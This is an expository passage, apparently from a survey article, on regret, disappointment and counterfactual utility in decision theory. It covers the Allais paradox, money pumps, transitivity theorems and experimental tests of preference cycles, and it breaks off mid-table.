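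Counting feelings as part of the outcome is not connected to the rest of decision theory. Economists have detailed theories of regret and disappointment, but describing an outcome as "nothing, with regret" does not use them.

Baccelli and Mongin try to repair these faults by replacing the label with a full theory. They find that the theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

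Regret is compatible with the sure-thing principle. When a single draw determines the outcome of both options, the regrets are the same in both of Allais's pairs, so a person who follows Savage's minimax regret rule, for example, takes the safer option both times. Loomes and Sugden get the Allais pattern only when each option has its own draw, and the choices then violate the independence axiom.

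Disappointment reproduces the choices, as the models in the disappointment section do. But those models compare what a person gets on one ball with what she would have got on others, and the sure-thing principle forbids such comparisons from mattering. (Baccelli and Mongin derive the choices with a rule that looks only at the worst result. That rule in fact favours the safe option in both pairs, since its worst result in the second pair is only 0.11 million below average. The derivation does work when the person averages over the results.)

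The dilemma depends on outcomes still being sums of money once the full theory is in place. A defender of redescription can reject that premise and build the whole disappointment theory into the outcomes. On balls 11 to 99 of the first pair, the safe option then gives "1 million, as expected", while the risky option, whose average prize is 1.39 million, gives "1 million, 0.39 million below average". The two options no longer share an outcome on any ball, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply and the choices don't violate it. The defender escapes the dilemma but still faces the charge of triviality.

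Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add an argument from two-stage lotteries. The risky option in either pair amounts to an 11 per cent chance of playing the lottery l described earlier, which pays 5 million or nothing. Suppose someone reaches l and loses. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why she should feel worse if she came to l from the first pair, because the other first-stage prizes are already out of reach and the past should not matter. This argument is less convincing than the dilemma. The person Allais had in mind does remember that she could have had a million for certain, and she disputes the assumption that the past should not matter.

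They also call it "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret on outcomes such as "nothing, with regret". Bell's 1982 theory seems to be a counterexample, because its outcomes include both the amount received and the amount the other option would have paid. The theory has content because it gives a formula for how utility depends on the two amounts.

Baccelli and Mongin view redescription more favorably when it is applied to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, in which people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. The redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes, and separates uncertainty about what an urn contains from uncertainty about which ball will be drawn. Existing theories can use this separation to derive the choices, but they still depart from the original theory because they apply expected utility to each kind of uncertainty and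 not to both together.

### Schwarz: outcomes include everything a person cares about

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because the two sides mean different things by "utility". Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, which they can do if people assign utilities to material goods, regardless of how they acquire them, and maximise expected utility. Philosophers want a general account of how someone should act, given her goals and her information. Their utility function represents everything she ultimately cares about, which may include safety, fairness, politeness and the avoidance of regret.

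He accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit the philosophers' version, because we can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in just that way, and she would be pursuing her goal well. So he wants only trivial limits on redescription. He also doesn't think redescription is unsystematic. A theorist could let an outcome be a complete description of how the world would be if the person took the option, which would include whatever she cares about. He sees no reason to treat a description in terms of money as the correct one and any other as a "redescription".

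Schwarz's argument is a good answer to the charge that redescription is an ad hoc trick. He accepts the objection that his theory is empty, since on its own it predicts no behaviour. He suggests that someone who wants predictions could keep the expected-utility formula and restrict the utility function, which is how Bell's theory gets its predictions. This suggests that the content of an emotional theory lies less in counting regret as part of an outcome than in claiming that regret grows in a particular way with the size of what the person missed.

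### Buchak: features of the whole gamble

People care about some things that aren't part of any single outcome. For example, a gamble can be risky as a whole even though none of its prizes is. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, therefore keeps ordinary outcomes and changes the formula. It adjusts probabilities with a function r, which represents the person's attitude to risk. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst prize plus, for each better prize, the increase in utility over the prize just below it multiplied by r(the chance of getting at least that prize).

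For example, let r(p) = p^1.2, which gives chances short of certainty slightly less weight. In the first pair, the risky option is worth r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 0.15 = 0.997, and the safe one is worth 1. In the second pair, the risky option is worth 0.0726 and the safer one 0.0707. Preferring the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the second is the Allais pattern, and this formula produces it without a term for regret.

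According to Pettigrew, Buchak objects to redescribing the outcomes because decision theory is about choosing means to ends, where the options are the means and the outcomes are the ends. The outcome "nothing, from a gamble that risked a sure million" combines the means with the end, so a person who values it is no longer choosing means to an end.

Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care about how an outcome comes about. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person may think a prisoner's death worse if she kills him herself than if a firing squad does. Buchak could answer that this holds only in moral cases, but Pettigrew sees no reason for the restriction. He also shows that the preferences Buchak's theory allows can be written as expected utility over pairs of a prize and a gamble. The utility of a prize won in a gamble is its utility as a sure thing, multiplied by a factor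 that r and the probabilities determine. This also keeps utilities from proliferating, because the utilities of sure things fix all the others.

His construction shows that the redescription is possible, but the new utilities are hard to read as feelings. In the first risky option, the factors change the utility of 5 million from 1.15 to 0.726 and that of 1 million from 1 to 1.039, so the larger prize now seems worse than the smaller one. The utility of winning nothing stays at 0. If we had set the utility of 5 million at 0 and counted downwards, as the theory allows, the same factors would keep 5 million as the better prize and make winning nothing worse than it is as a sure thing. Her choices are the same on both scales, so the numbers reproduce what she does but don't measure how glad or sorry each prize would make her.

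### Bradley and Stefánsson: valuing what could have been

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) agree with Broome that what might have happened can matter to a person. They object to adding "with regret" to an outcome without explaining how the regret arises from the options. They also want a theory that doesn't require anyone to rank impossible acts.

They find one in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory dates from 1965. Jeffrey did not separate states, acts and outcomes. Everything that a person can believe or want is a proposition, such as "I take the gamble" or "I win nothing". The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true:

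desirability of A = the sum of desirability(w) × probability(w, given A) over all the ways w.

The theory does not build acts by assigning every outcome to every state, so it does not need the outcome "nothing, having missed a sure million" to be available in every state.

Jeffrey's theory had no propositions about what would have happened, and he doubted that anyone could give a satisfactory account of them. Bradley and Stefánsson supply one by describing each possibility as a combination of worlds, which includes the world as it is and the world as it would be if, for example, the person had chosen differently. They can exclude combinations that make no sense, and assign probabilities and desirabilities to the rest just as they would to ordinary facts.

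The Allais preference becomes a preference between two such combinations. In both, the person took the risky option and won nothing. In the first, the other option would have guaranteed a win, and in the second it would not. She prefers the second. With desirabilities of −1 for the first and 0 for the second, the arithmetic is the same as at the start of this section. But a fact about what she could have had, which follows from the options themselves, now replaces the "with regret" label that a theorist attached to one cell.

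The same device handles a problem that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either. Expected utility cannot represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the average of two numbers is never larger than both. Suppose instead that Bob getting the kidney has a desirability of 1 if Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way, and 0.8 if she never had a chance, and likewise with the names reversed. The coin toss is then worth 1, and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 0.8. Broome adds regret to one problem and fairness to the other, but Bradley and Stefánsson treat both as cases in which a person cares about what could have been. They note that Buchak's theory cannot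 represent the preference for the coin, because it never values a lottery above its best prize.

Bradley and Stefánsson also separate two assumptions that defenders of expected utility tend to treat as one. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that a coin lands either heads or tails, so what a person would get on tails should not "contaminate" the value of what she gets on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson call the idea behind this argument ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The sure-thing principle depends on a different idea, separability, which says that the value of what would happen in one case does not depend on what would happen in another. Someone could care about both cases and still value each independently. Bradley and Stefánsson show that, given Jeffrey's other assumptions, a person maximises expected utility exactly when she satisfies both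 conditions.

Bradley and Stefánsson think these conditions ask too much, partly because separability restricts beliefs as well as values. It implies that learning what would happen on one supposition gives no information about what would happen on another. But suppose that one of two boxes contains a prize, and a person who is about to open the left one learns that she would win if she opened the right one. She is entitled to conclude that the left box is empty. They infer that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility.

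Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey's theory can support this conclusion, because a person's preferences usually don't determine her probabilities in his theory, as they do in Savage's. Suppose someone's preferences fit the belief that heads and tails are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The same preferences may fit equally well the belief that heads has a probability of 75 per cent, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The average desirability is 0 in both cases. The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit, or if the theory starts from separate judgements about which propositions are more probable. Both remedies add an assumption that Savage's theory does not need.

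The theory is also more permissive than the regret and disappointment models. Preferences must still meet Jeffrey's conditions. For example, if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" can be no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. But those conditions don't require a person to mind missing a sure million, or to find missing 5 million worse than missing 1 million. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that they only partly explain the Allais choices, and they leave it to psychology to explain why people care about what could have been.

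## Whether acting on anticipated feelings is rational

Someone who lets regret, disappointment or anxiety guide her choices will often end up with less money than someone who ignores them. This alone is not an objection, because she also spares herself some unpleasant feelings. But critics of these theories argue that she may trade in circles, accept worse odds of every prize, or drop her plans when nothing has changed. Some also think the feelings themselves are a mistake.

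### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person wants to make, that leaves her with what she had at the start and less money. The woman in the regret section seems vulnerable to one because she has a preference cycle. She prefers the sure sum to the likely bet, the likely bet to the long shot, and the long shot to the sure sum.

Suppose she owns the likely bet and a trader charges her a fee for each swap. Each fee lowers her choiceless utility by 0.03 in every state, about as much as reducing the sure 4 to 3.95 would.

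| Swap | Net advantage before the fee | Net advantage after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Likely bet for sure sum | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sure sum for long shot | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Long shot for likely bet | 0.46 | 0.40 |

She accepts all three swaps. The fees she has already paid don't deter her, because they are the same whether or not she makes the next swap. She then owns the likely bet again and is 0.09 worse off in every state. After 34 rounds she has paid more than the sure 4 was worth to her.

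Loomes and Sugden answer with their 1987 theory for larger sets of options, in which a person avoids the money pump by considering all the available options together instead of two at a time. Quiggin's simpler rule also prevents the pump in this example. Once she knows that all three bets are available, the rule ranks the likely bet first, and she refuses every swap because she already owns that bet.

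This is a good answer if the trader makes his offers openly. If each offer comes as a surprise, she may pay for a round or two before she sees the pattern, but she has no reason to continue after that. However, under Quiggin's rule she is better off when the long shot is not on the menu, so a trader could threaten to add it. By the formula, she would give up as much as 6.39 in choiceless utility to stop him, twice the value of the sure 4. A person who maximises ordinary expected utility never pays to have fewer options.

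### Why regret and transitivity conflict

Bikhchandani and Segal's *Transitive regret* (2011) proved that the only regret-based preferences that never produce a cycle are those of expected utility theory, so a defender who finds a regret function without cycles has returned to expected utility. Their definition of regret is very general. For each state, a function ψ(x, y) measures how the person feels about getting x when the other option pays y. It is zero when x equals y, rises with x and falls with y. A rule V then turns these feelings and their probabilities into one number, and the person finds the first option at least as good as the second if that number is zero or more. Loomes and Sugden's probability-weighted sum is one such rule, but V need not be a sum.

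The theorem assumes that her preferences are complete (she can compare any two options), transitive and continuous, and that she prefers an option that pays more in every state. If her preferences are also based on regret in this sense, they are expected-utility preferences.

A short argument shows why this holds for Loomes and Sugden's sum. It uses any three prizes x, y and z, three equally likely states, and three options that rotate the prizes across the states.

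| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | x | y | z |
| Option B | y | z | x |
| Option C | z | x | y |

The net advantage of A over B is one third of Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) + Ψ(z, x), and so are the net advantages of B over C and of C over A. If the total is positive, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it is negative, the cycle runs the other way. Only a total of zero avoids a cycle, and if the total is zero for all prizes, then Ψ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y), as in expected utility theory. With choiceless utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and Q(x) = x^1.5, the total is 1 + 1 − 2.83 = −0.83, so she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

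*Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) identified a problem in the published proof. The proof's first step, Proposition 1, was that a person must be indifferent between two options that give the same prizes with the same probabilities. As printed, the proposition did not require completeness, and the paper gives two rules that satisfy the proposition's conditions but not its conclusion. In one, V is always −1, so the person finds no option at least as good as any other, and she never violates transitivity because she never ranks anything. In the other, each option is at least as good as itself and nothing else.

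Both examples describe someone who cannot compare different options at all, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accepted the correction and restated the proposition with completeness and monotonicity as assumptions, which the theorem had already included.

They also conceded that the proposition followed directly from their kind of continuity. They had counted two options as close whenever their probabilities were close, so options with identical probabilities were already interchangeable. A defender of regret could fairly object, since a person who fears regret cares about what each option pays in the same state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024) answered this objection in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* by proving the proposition from a weaker assumption, in which two options are close only if they are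 likely to pay nearly the same amounts in the same states.

Regret conflicts with transitivity only when the options' outcomes can be matched state by state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014) found that when each option's outcome is drawn independently, preferences based on regret can be transitive without reducing to expected utility. Even for matched options, regret theory weakens the standard axioms less than its preference cycles suggest. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) lists the five conditions that characterise it: completeness, continuity, monotonicity, a consistency condition on trade-offs, and a weak form of transitivity that applies when one option pays at least as much as another in every state.

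### Worse odds of every prize

The rotated options A, B and C all pay the same three prizes with a chance of one third each, yet the woman with the convex Q is not indifferent between any two of them and will pay for the arrangement she prefers. In Fishburn's die example, she chose the second act because she dreaded missing 500 dollars on a six. If the first act paid 50 dollars more on every face, it would be ahead by 150 dollars on five faces and behind by 450 on the sixth. In hundreds of dollars, the advantages would weigh 5 × 1.5^1.5 = 9.2 and the disadvantage 4.5^1.5 = 9.5, so she would still choose the second act. She would then violate stochastic dominance, because she would be choosing sums from 500 to 1,000 dollars over sums from 550 to 1,050 with the same odds.

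Defenders of the regret-averse chooser can point out that she never takes an option that gives a worse result in every state, because every term in her sum would then be negative. She also never violates stochastic dominance when the options are independent. Improving one option's odds then improves how it compares with each possible result of the other, so she always chooses the option with better odds.

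Whether the violation with one die is a fault depends on whether she has a reason to care which results the acts give on the same roll. She has a reason if she sees the die come up six and knows that the second act would have paid 1,000. She has none if a computer rolls the die and pays her without showing her the face, but Loomes and Sugden's formula still has her choose the second act. That choice is hard to defend, and models in which regret depends on what the person will learn handle this case better.

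Disappointment produces a different violation in Bell's formula when the strength of disappointment, d, exceeds the strength of elation, e, by more than 1. These are the values of a chance of winning 100 when d − e is 1.5.

| Chance of winning 100 | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −3.5 |
| 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 100 |

She would pay 3.5 to get rid of a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning 100. The ticket raises her average payoff, and nine times out of ten she gets less than that average. Some people do stay out of raffles to avoid getting their hopes up, and if they judge their own feelings correctly, it is not obvious that they are making a mistake. But few people would pay to have a ticket taken away, and even fewer would do so however large the prize, as the formula implies she would.

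The violation is also easy to avoid, since a better chance of winning never lowers the value if d − e is at most 1. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the limit for a single prize is λ = 2. Gul's theory needs no limit, because the value of a gamble always lies between its worst and best prizes and rises with the chance of the best. Dominance violations are therefore an objection only to certain formulas with strong enough disappointment, whereas regret theory's violations appear as soon as Q is curved and one draw settles both options.

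### Plans that a person later drops

Anxiety can cause dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to depart from it although nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose a woman learns on Monday that on Friday she can have either 100 for certain or a coin toss for 220 or nothing. Her utility equals money, but expecting to gamble would make her anxious all week, which is as bad for her as losing 20. On Monday the gamble is worth 110 − 20 = 90 to her, so she plans to take the 100. By Friday her choice can no longer affect the week's anxiety, so she prefers the gamble, which is now worth 110.

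On Monday she values the gamble at 110 − 20 = 90, subtracting 20 for the wait, so she plans to take the sure 100. On Friday the wait is over, so she values the gamble at 110 and prefers it, although her tastes haven't changed and she has learned nothing new.

What she gets in total depends on what she believed during the week.

| | Anxiety during the week | Average result on Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
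| She binds herself to the sure sum on Monday | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| She foresees that she will switch | −20 | 110 | 90 |
| She wrongly believes that she will keep to her plan | 0 | 110 | 110 |

If she foresees the switch, she will worry all week about a gamble she did not plan to take. She would therefore pay up to 10 on Monday for a contract that forced her to take the sure sum. Her total is highest if she wrongly expects to take the sure sum, but after a few such weeks she will expect to switch, and the anxiety will return.

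An adviser might side with her Monday preference because it counts the week of worry, or with her Friday preference because the worry is by then in the past. The two preferences are consistent about what is good for her, because they apply to different choices. On Monday she is choosing a week and a prize, so good advice is to commit herself to the 100 if she can. On Friday she is choosing only a prize, and taking the 100 would not make the past week any calmer, so the gamble is better. The main reason to keep to the plan on Friday would be that she expects more choices like this one and wants to be able to trust her own plans. Her case differs from that of the angry employee, who sends the email while thinking that waiting would be better, because on Friday she does not think she is making a mistake.

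Disappointment can have the same effect. Suppose she has an 11 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, and otherwise gets nothing. At the second stage she can take 1 million or play the lottery l, which pays 5 million with probability 10/11. Before the first stage, her choice is the second Allais pair, in which Gul's formula with β = 1 favours the riskier option, so she plans to play l. If she reaches the second stage, the million is worth 1 and l only 0.958, so she takes the million instead.

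A trader can exploit this. She starts with a ticket that pays 1 million if she reaches the second stage, and she pays him a little to replace the million with l. If she reaches that stage, she pays him again to change it back. She has then paid twice and holds the same ticket she started with.

Like the anxious woman, she can protect herself by looking ahead and refusing the first trade if she knows that she will change back. Whether she changes back also depends on what she expects at the second stage. The calculation above assumes that, once there, she forgets how unlikely she was to reach it and takes the sure million as her new benchmark. If she instead keeps her old benchmark, the 0.0605 that her plan was worth at the start, any win delights her. With shortfalls counted double, l then beats the benchmark by 0.98 on average and the million beats it by 0.94, so she keeps to her plan.

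Mark Machina defended looking back in this way in 1989. His example is a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the child who lost asks for another, arguing that the mother still prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat. The mother refuses because that child has already had a chance. If the past should not matter, as Mongin and Baccelli argue, she would have to keep tossing the coin forever. But Machina's defence works better for fairness than for disappointment, because the mother can decide to honour the first toss, whereas people can't choose what disappoints them. If people quickly get used to a sure million being on offer, a disappointment-averse person will drop her plan, however good her reasons for keeping it.

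Lotito notes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that economists first studied dynamic inconsistency in people whose tastes change over time, and only later in people whose preferences about risk violate expected utility theory. Gul's chooser belongs to the second group. The anxious woman is closer to the first, though she changes her mind because the anxiety is behind her, not because her tastes have changed.

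### Whether the feeling itself is a mistake

In their 1982 article, Loomes and Sugden held that choices can be rational or irrational, but experiences such as regret cannot. They saw no reason to call someone who feels regret irrational for consistently taking it into account. In 2015 the economists Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker took the opposite view and called regret needless self-harm, because after a bad result it makes the person worse off without changing anything.

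The two positions partly address different questions. Loomes and Sugden consider whether a choice is rational given the feeling, while Bleichrodt and Wakker consider whether the feeling itself is rational. A man who is afraid of flying may be right to take the train even if his fear is unreasonable, because he would still feel it on the plane.

How much weight each argument deserves depends on whether the person can change the feeling, and at what cost. Suppose a woman can choose between a sure 100 and a gamble that pays 110 on average, and the regret she would feel over the gamble is, on average, as bad for her as losing 15. She does better with the sure 100. But if she faces fifty such choices and always takes the sure 100, she gives up 500 on average. If she could train herself out of the regret, or arrange never to look up the results, for a total of 200, she should do so. Her case supports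 Loomes and Sugden on each single choice and Bleichrodt and Wakker on her life as a whole.

Regret can also be useful, since someone who regrets a careless decision may take more care next time. But R in Loomes and Sugden's formula depends only on what the two options paid, not on whether the decision was careless. A woman who draws ball 100 suffers the same regret whether she thought hard about the odds or never read them. If the gamble was the best choice on the information she had, she has nothing to learn from losing, and the charge of needless self-harm is most convincing. The charge is weaker against regret for a real mistake and against anxiety, which comes before the result and which people find hard to reason away.

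Loomes and Sugden's defence is also weaker when a person chooses for somebody else. A doctor might pick a treatment with a lower chance of survival because she would feel worse about one kind of death than another. She would then be protecting herself by putting her patient at greater risk. She would have a better reason for the same choice if she thought that killing a patient with a new drug was worse than failing to save one, whatever she would feel about it.

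### The axioms applied to everything that might have happened

Statisticians represent such views with a counterfactual utility, which depends on the decision, its result, and what the other decisions would have led to. Regret and the rule "do no harm" are two examples. Critics have objected that counterfactual utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that whether they do depends on what the preferences are about.

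In an example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, a person must play Russian roulette and can choose a gun with a 1-in-6 chance of death or one with a 1-in-7 chance. Her counterfactual utility is 1 if she chooses the 1-in-6 gun and survives when the other would have killed her, 0.5 if she chooses the 1-in-7 gun and survives when the other would have killed her, and 0 otherwise. If the guns are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7 = 0.119 for the 1-in-6 gun and 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 0.071 for the 1-in-7 gun. Maximizing expected utility therefore means choosing the more dangerous gun.

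Koch and colleagues reply with the example of a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. The probabilities are the same as in Russian roulette, with a new arrest in place of death. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14 per cent of people and cause one for 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may reasonably choose release. They conclude that the utility function was wrong for Russian roulette, not that counterfactual utility is incoherent. This is a fair reply to the charge of nonsense, but the judge doesn't need a counterfactual utility to reach the decision. As Koch and colleagues note, an ordinary utility function that subtracts something for choosing one of the options can give the same recommendation. Here, subtracting anything above 1/42 for bail would be enough.

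Their main theorem applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) to complete records instead of results. A record lists the decision and the outcome of every option, such as "took the gamble, got nothing, would have got 3,000". A person's preferences over lotteries of these records satisfy the axioms if and only if the person maximises the expected value of a counterfactual utility function, which is unique up to scale and origin.

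The Allais pattern then violates no axiom. Koch and colleagues use a version by Kahneman and Tversky, in which most people prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If outcomes are only amounts of money, the second pair is the first with a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing added to each option, so independence requires the same choice in both. The second pair is no longer such a mixture if outcomes also record what the person missed. If the two bets are drawn separately, there is a 15 per cent chance that the 4,000 bet wins and the 3,000 bet loses. A person who chose the 3,000 bet would then get nothing and miss 4,000, which cannot happen in the first pair because the 3,000 is certain.

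The utility function they use to reproduce the choices is less convincing. A person who gets y when the other option pays z has a utility of

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

and the example works with λ at 0.003 or more. At 0.003, missing 4,000 dollars is as bad for her as losing about 163,000. The example shows that the choices are consistent with the axioms, but nobody's regret is that strong.

The axioms require the person to compare more than the options available to her. For example, she must also rank the gamble when the other option pays well against the sure sum when the other option pays badly. Koch and colleagues give the example of a government that can afford to try a policy in only one of two cities with different populations. Without such comparisons, her choices determine her utility function only up to an arbitrary amount for each set of possible outcomes.

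Someone who does not care about what she missed satisfies one more axiom, that the outcomes of rejected options are irrelevant. Adding this axiom reduces the theory to ordinary expected utility. Regret is compatible with the four classical axioms, so the dispute is over whether to accept the fifth. Gelman (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, hopes that the paper will clear up the confusion, but says he has "never thought that the decision-theoretic concept of 'regret' makes sense". He rejects the motive rather than the mathematics, so a theorem about consistency would not change his mind.

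According to Koch and colleagues, the cycles come from translating preferences about records back into preferences about plain lotteries. They illustrate this with three lotteries, each giving one of three numbers with equal probability.

| Lottery | Possible payments | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4 or 9 | b, five times in nine |
| b | 1, 6 or 8 | c, five times in nine |
| c | 3, 5 or 7 | a, five times in nine |

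Suppose a person cares only about getting more than the other lottery would have paid. Offered two lotteries at a time, she takes a over b, b over c and c over a. Her preferences are still transitive if the description of each option includes the alternative. "Taking a when b was the alternative" is worth 5/9 to her, and "taking a when c was the alternative" is worth 4/9. The cycle appears only if we leave out the alternative and call both of them "a".

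Broome's Maurice escaped his cycle in the same way, so the same worry arises that transitivity has become too easy to satisfy. It also doesn't stop the money pump, because she gains 1/9 from every swap, so a trader who offers her the lotteries two at a time can still charge her for each one. Koch and colleagues also confirm Bikhchandani and Segal's result that pairwise choices are free of cycles for every pairing of prizes only if the counterfactual utility is u(what she gets) plus a term that is the same whichever option she takes, and so never affects her choice. Regret proportional to the shortfall is of this kind, since c₁ + k(c₁ − c₂) equals (1 + 2k)c₁ − k(c₁ + c₂).

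Another translation always avoids cycles. It fixes the full set of lotteries in advance and lets her utility depend on all of them, even those she can't currently choose. If she cares about how many of the other two lotteries hers beats, then a, b and c are each worth 5/9 + 4/9 = 1. She is indifferent between them and pays the trader nothing, which is Loomes and Sugden's answer in another form. But her choice between two options may then depend on a third that she can't choose. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, a sure prize is worth more to a person the less likely a third lottery is to pay out. She prefers the sure prize to an even chance of the same prize if the third lottery pays out one time in four, but prefers the even chance if it pays out three times in four.

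## Whether choices show regret and disappointment

Whether it is rational to act on regret or disappointment matters in practice only if people do it. Economists have tested whether they do since the 1980s, mostly by offering students gambles for small sums. This is difficult because economists also infer utility from choices, so the utility function they measure may already include the feeling they are looking for.

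Suppose a woman would sell an even chance of 100 or nothing for 40. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that 40 has a utility of 0.5 for her, on a scale where 0 has utility 0 and 100 has utility 1. But Bell's formula also gives a selling price of 40 for someone who values every unit of money equally, if d exceeds e by 0.4. If the analyst keeps the curved utility function and adds Bell's term to it, he counts the same caution twice. The gamble's value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and with a power function for utility, he predicts that she will sell for about 30.

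### Measuring the regret function

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this mistake with the questions described in the regret section, which produce a series of sums separated by equal steps in utility, whatever the shape of the regret function Q. The series starts at 20 euros. Call the next sums x₁ to x₅. To measure Q, the experimenters then look for the amount z that makes two gambles equally good:

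- x₄ with probability p, and otherwise 20 euros
- x₃ with probability p, and otherwise z

The first gamble is ahead by one step with probability p, and the second is ahead by the distance from 20 to z with probability 1 − p. If one step has a weight of 1, the distance from 20 to z must have a weight of p/(1 − p). At p = 3/4 that weight is 3, so z would be three steps above 20 if Q were a straight line. The participants, who were students in Barcelona, put z much lower.

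| p | Distance if Q is straight | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.33 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2/5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3/5 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Small differences therefore get less than proportional weight and large ones more, so Q is convex. The best-fitting powers were 1.89 and 1.73, a little above the 1.5 used in the earlier examples. By one criterion, Q was convex for 37 students and concave for 4 in the first measurement, and convex for 41 and concave for 5 in the second. Utility was almost linear, with average steps of 13 to 17 euros between 20 and 93 euros.

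The same answers also fit prospect theory if people exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues included a question to separate the two theories. At even chances, regret theory predicts that z is one step above 20 for any Q, while prospect theory predicts a lower z if people give a 50 per cent chance a weight below one half. The average answers were 30.7 and 25.9 euros, compared with regret theory's predictions of 32.2 and 26.7, and neither difference was statistically significant.

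But before calculating these averages, the experimenters removed seven students whose answers to this same question were far from regret theory's prediction, and four more from the first measurement only, which makes the test weaker than it looks. With everyone included, the gap in the first measurement was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

### Rearranging the prizes

Regret theory also makes a prediction that can be tested without measuring Q. If an experimenter changes which prizes fall on the same ticket but keeps each option's prizes and odds, regret should change, while disappointment should stay the same because it depends on one option at a time.

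Suppose one draw from 100 numbered tickets decides two gambles, a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Let choiceless utility be money in thousands, and let Q(x) = x^1.5.

| Tickets that win 4,000 | Tickets that win 3,000 | Net advantage of the 4,000 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1–25 | 0.20 × Q(1) − 0.05 × Q(3) = −0.06 |
| 1–20 | 21–45 | 0.20 × Q(4) − 0.25 × Q(3) = +0.30 |

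A person with this Q takes the 3,000 bet when the winning tickets overlap and the 4,000 bet when they don't. Experimenters call this a juxtaposition effect.

The early results were encouraging. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, noted that most existing experiments had tested conventional theory, and designed one to compare the importance of regret and disappointment directly. Loomes (1988), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Prospects*, rephrased problems in ways that should make no difference to someone who cares only about prizes and odds, and his results favoured regret theory. Starmer and Sugden (1989) used pairs of bets like those in the table, some with real gains and others with real losses. Rearranging the prizes shifted people's choices in the direction regret theory predicts.

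### Cycles in the laboratory

Preference cycles are the theory's most distinctive prediction. Experiments on preference reversals had already suggested that such cycles exist, but those experiments relied on selling prices. Typically, a participant names the lowest price she would accept for a bet and sells it if a random offer is at least that high. Critics showed that this method reveals her true price only if she obeys the independence axiom, which many people violate.

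Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, therefore asked only for choices and found the same pattern. In their larger experiment, reported in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), 200 students each made twenty choices between pairs of bets. Fifteen of these choices came from five sets of three bets. A die selected one choice for payment, and the student opened a sealed envelope containing a ticket with a number from 1 to 100. The number determined what both bets paid, so she could work out what she would have received from the other one.

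One set was the three bets from the regret section: a 30 per cent chance of £18, a 60 per cent chance of £8, and a certain £4. Of the 100 students who saw this set, 16 chose in a cycle that regret theory allows, taking the 60 per cent bet over the 30 per cent bet, the certain £4 over the 60 per cent bet, and the 30 per cent bet over the certain £4. Only 2 showed the opposite cycle, which regret theory rules out.

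In each of the experiment's ten sets, 14 to 29 per cent of students cycled. The predicted cycle was more common than the opposite one in all ten sets, and significantly so in seven. Altogether, 98 students cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

Paying for one random choice could not have caused this difference, even if some students treated the twenty choices as a single large gamble. A student who cycles in either direction picks each of the three bets once, so both cycles give her the same large gamble and she has no reason to prefer one cycle over the other.

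### One prize in two columns

A simpler explanation, proposed soon afterwards, was the way experimenters displayed the bets. They usually drew a table with one column for each group of tickets. When the likely bet appeared beside the long shot, its £8 prize filled two columns, tickets 1–30 and 31–60. Beside the sure sum, it filled a single column, tickets 1–60. If people give a prize more weight when they see it twice, the likely bet looks better beside the long shot than beside the sure sum. Experimenters call this event-splitting.

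Event-splitting can produce the whole cycle without any regret. Suppose utility is x^0.8 as before, a 30 per cent column has a weight of 0.32, and a 60 per cent column has a weight of 0.47.

| Choice | Value of the first bet | Value of the second bet |
|---|---|---|
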